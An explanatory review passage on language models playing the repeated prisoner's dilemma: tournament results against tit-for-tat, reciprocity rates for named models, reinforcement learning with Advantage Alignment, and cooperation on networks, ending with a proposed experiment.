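In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies. Each tournament had 24 agents, with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies, four of which were versions or close relatives of tit-for-tat. After each phase, strategies with higher payoffs gained copies. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini cooperated.

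| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds, and to always defect if it is at most a quarter. Gemini's behaviour fits this well. GPT-4o mini cooperated most where cooperation was least rewarding, and selection had removed it by the third phase of the 75% tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

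Among tit-for-tat players, though, GPT-4o mini's unresponsiveness would be useful. Because these players copy others' moves, a single agent that cooperates 96% of the time regardless of what others do would eventually bring them all to 96% cooperation.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, mostly in ten-round games with an announced end. Opponents in the prisoner's dilemma included 13 fixed strategies, one of which was tit-for-tat. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It changed a lot between generations, falling across OpenAI's small models and rising across Google's. These figures may therefore not hold for later models from the same companies.

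Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated (p) or defected (q). Given these rates, the cooperation rate in a long match with a tit-for-tat player would settle at q/(1 − p + q), as it does between two forgiving reciprocators.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Calculated long-run level with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
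| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |

Every figure in the last column is below the 0.5 that tit-for-tat players reach by themselves when a coin toss decides their first moves. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always opens with cooperation and usually reciprocates it, which gives a high average over ten rounds. But in a long match it would break off cooperation slightly more often than it restored it, and tit-for-tat players would copy every lapse.

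These calculated levels are probably too low, because the measured rates pool all opponents and rounds, including the last rounds, when some models defect on purpose. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and 0% of tenth rounds. Even a small correction to the rates can raise the level a lot. If Claude Opus 4.6 left only 2% of cooperative moves unreturned in a match with no known end, the level would be 0.69. The average learner on Sheng and colleagues' lattice was forgiving enough to avoid this problem.

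In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the language models didn't adjust this way, and several kept cooperating out of what looks like habit.

### Language models trained on the game

A language model can also keep learning from its payoffs, as the Q-learners do. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to several open models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. They called the moves A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the dilemma. Pairs trained this way ended up with the payoffs of greedy play, however cooperative the models had been at the start. Some of the trained models also learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B,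 a larger model that kept cooperating too readily.

Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to each learning step. The term reinforces moves that also help the other player if the agent has recently been doing well, and discourages them if the agent has been doing badly. In effect, this builds reciprocity into training. The resulting agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy opponents.

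In the last test, which is the one most like the lattice, Piche and colleagues trained an agent with Advantage Alignment, froze it, and let an ordinary learner train against it. The learner failed to exploit the frozen agent and moved toward cooperation. So language models behave much like the simple learners. Two ordinary learners drift into defection, but one that faces a firm reciprocator learns to cooperate.

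### Language models on networks

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the large human experiment of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues with language models in place of people. The researchers tried nine open models on a lattice of 625 agents, then continued with a version of Llama 4 because its cooperation came closest to people's. It cooperated 29% of the time on the lattice and 31% on a network where some agents had many more connections than others, compared with 37% and 41% for people. As in the human experiment, the shape of the network made little difference.

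The model responded to its neighbours differently from people, most of all on the lattice. There, after it had defected, its willingness to cooperate moved in the opposite direction to people's as more neighbours cooperated. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) had earlier found that models on networks responded less to others than people do, and often fell into a two-round cycle of their own. Agents like these wouldn't make good reciprocators, and they don't cooperate steadily enough to act as zealots.

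None of these studies varied the share of language-model agents among tit-for-tat players, either in pairs or on a network. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues varied the mixture, but the other agents moved at random. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, language models started as 4 of the 24 agents, and selection then changed their numbers. A final tournament started with 12 out of 20 and no tit-for-tat players, and Gemini's cooperation rate was higher there, at 93%. Two other studies did not run this test either. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) pairs models with classic strategies in a tournament, and in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models write complete strategies that then compete over 1,000 rounds.

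Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by replacing five of a hundred tit-for-tat players with a language model and recording what the other ninety-five do. The results would probably depend on the model. One that cooperates by default should raise cooperation among the tit-for-tat players, while one that reciprocates strictly apart from occasional unprovoked defections could lower it.
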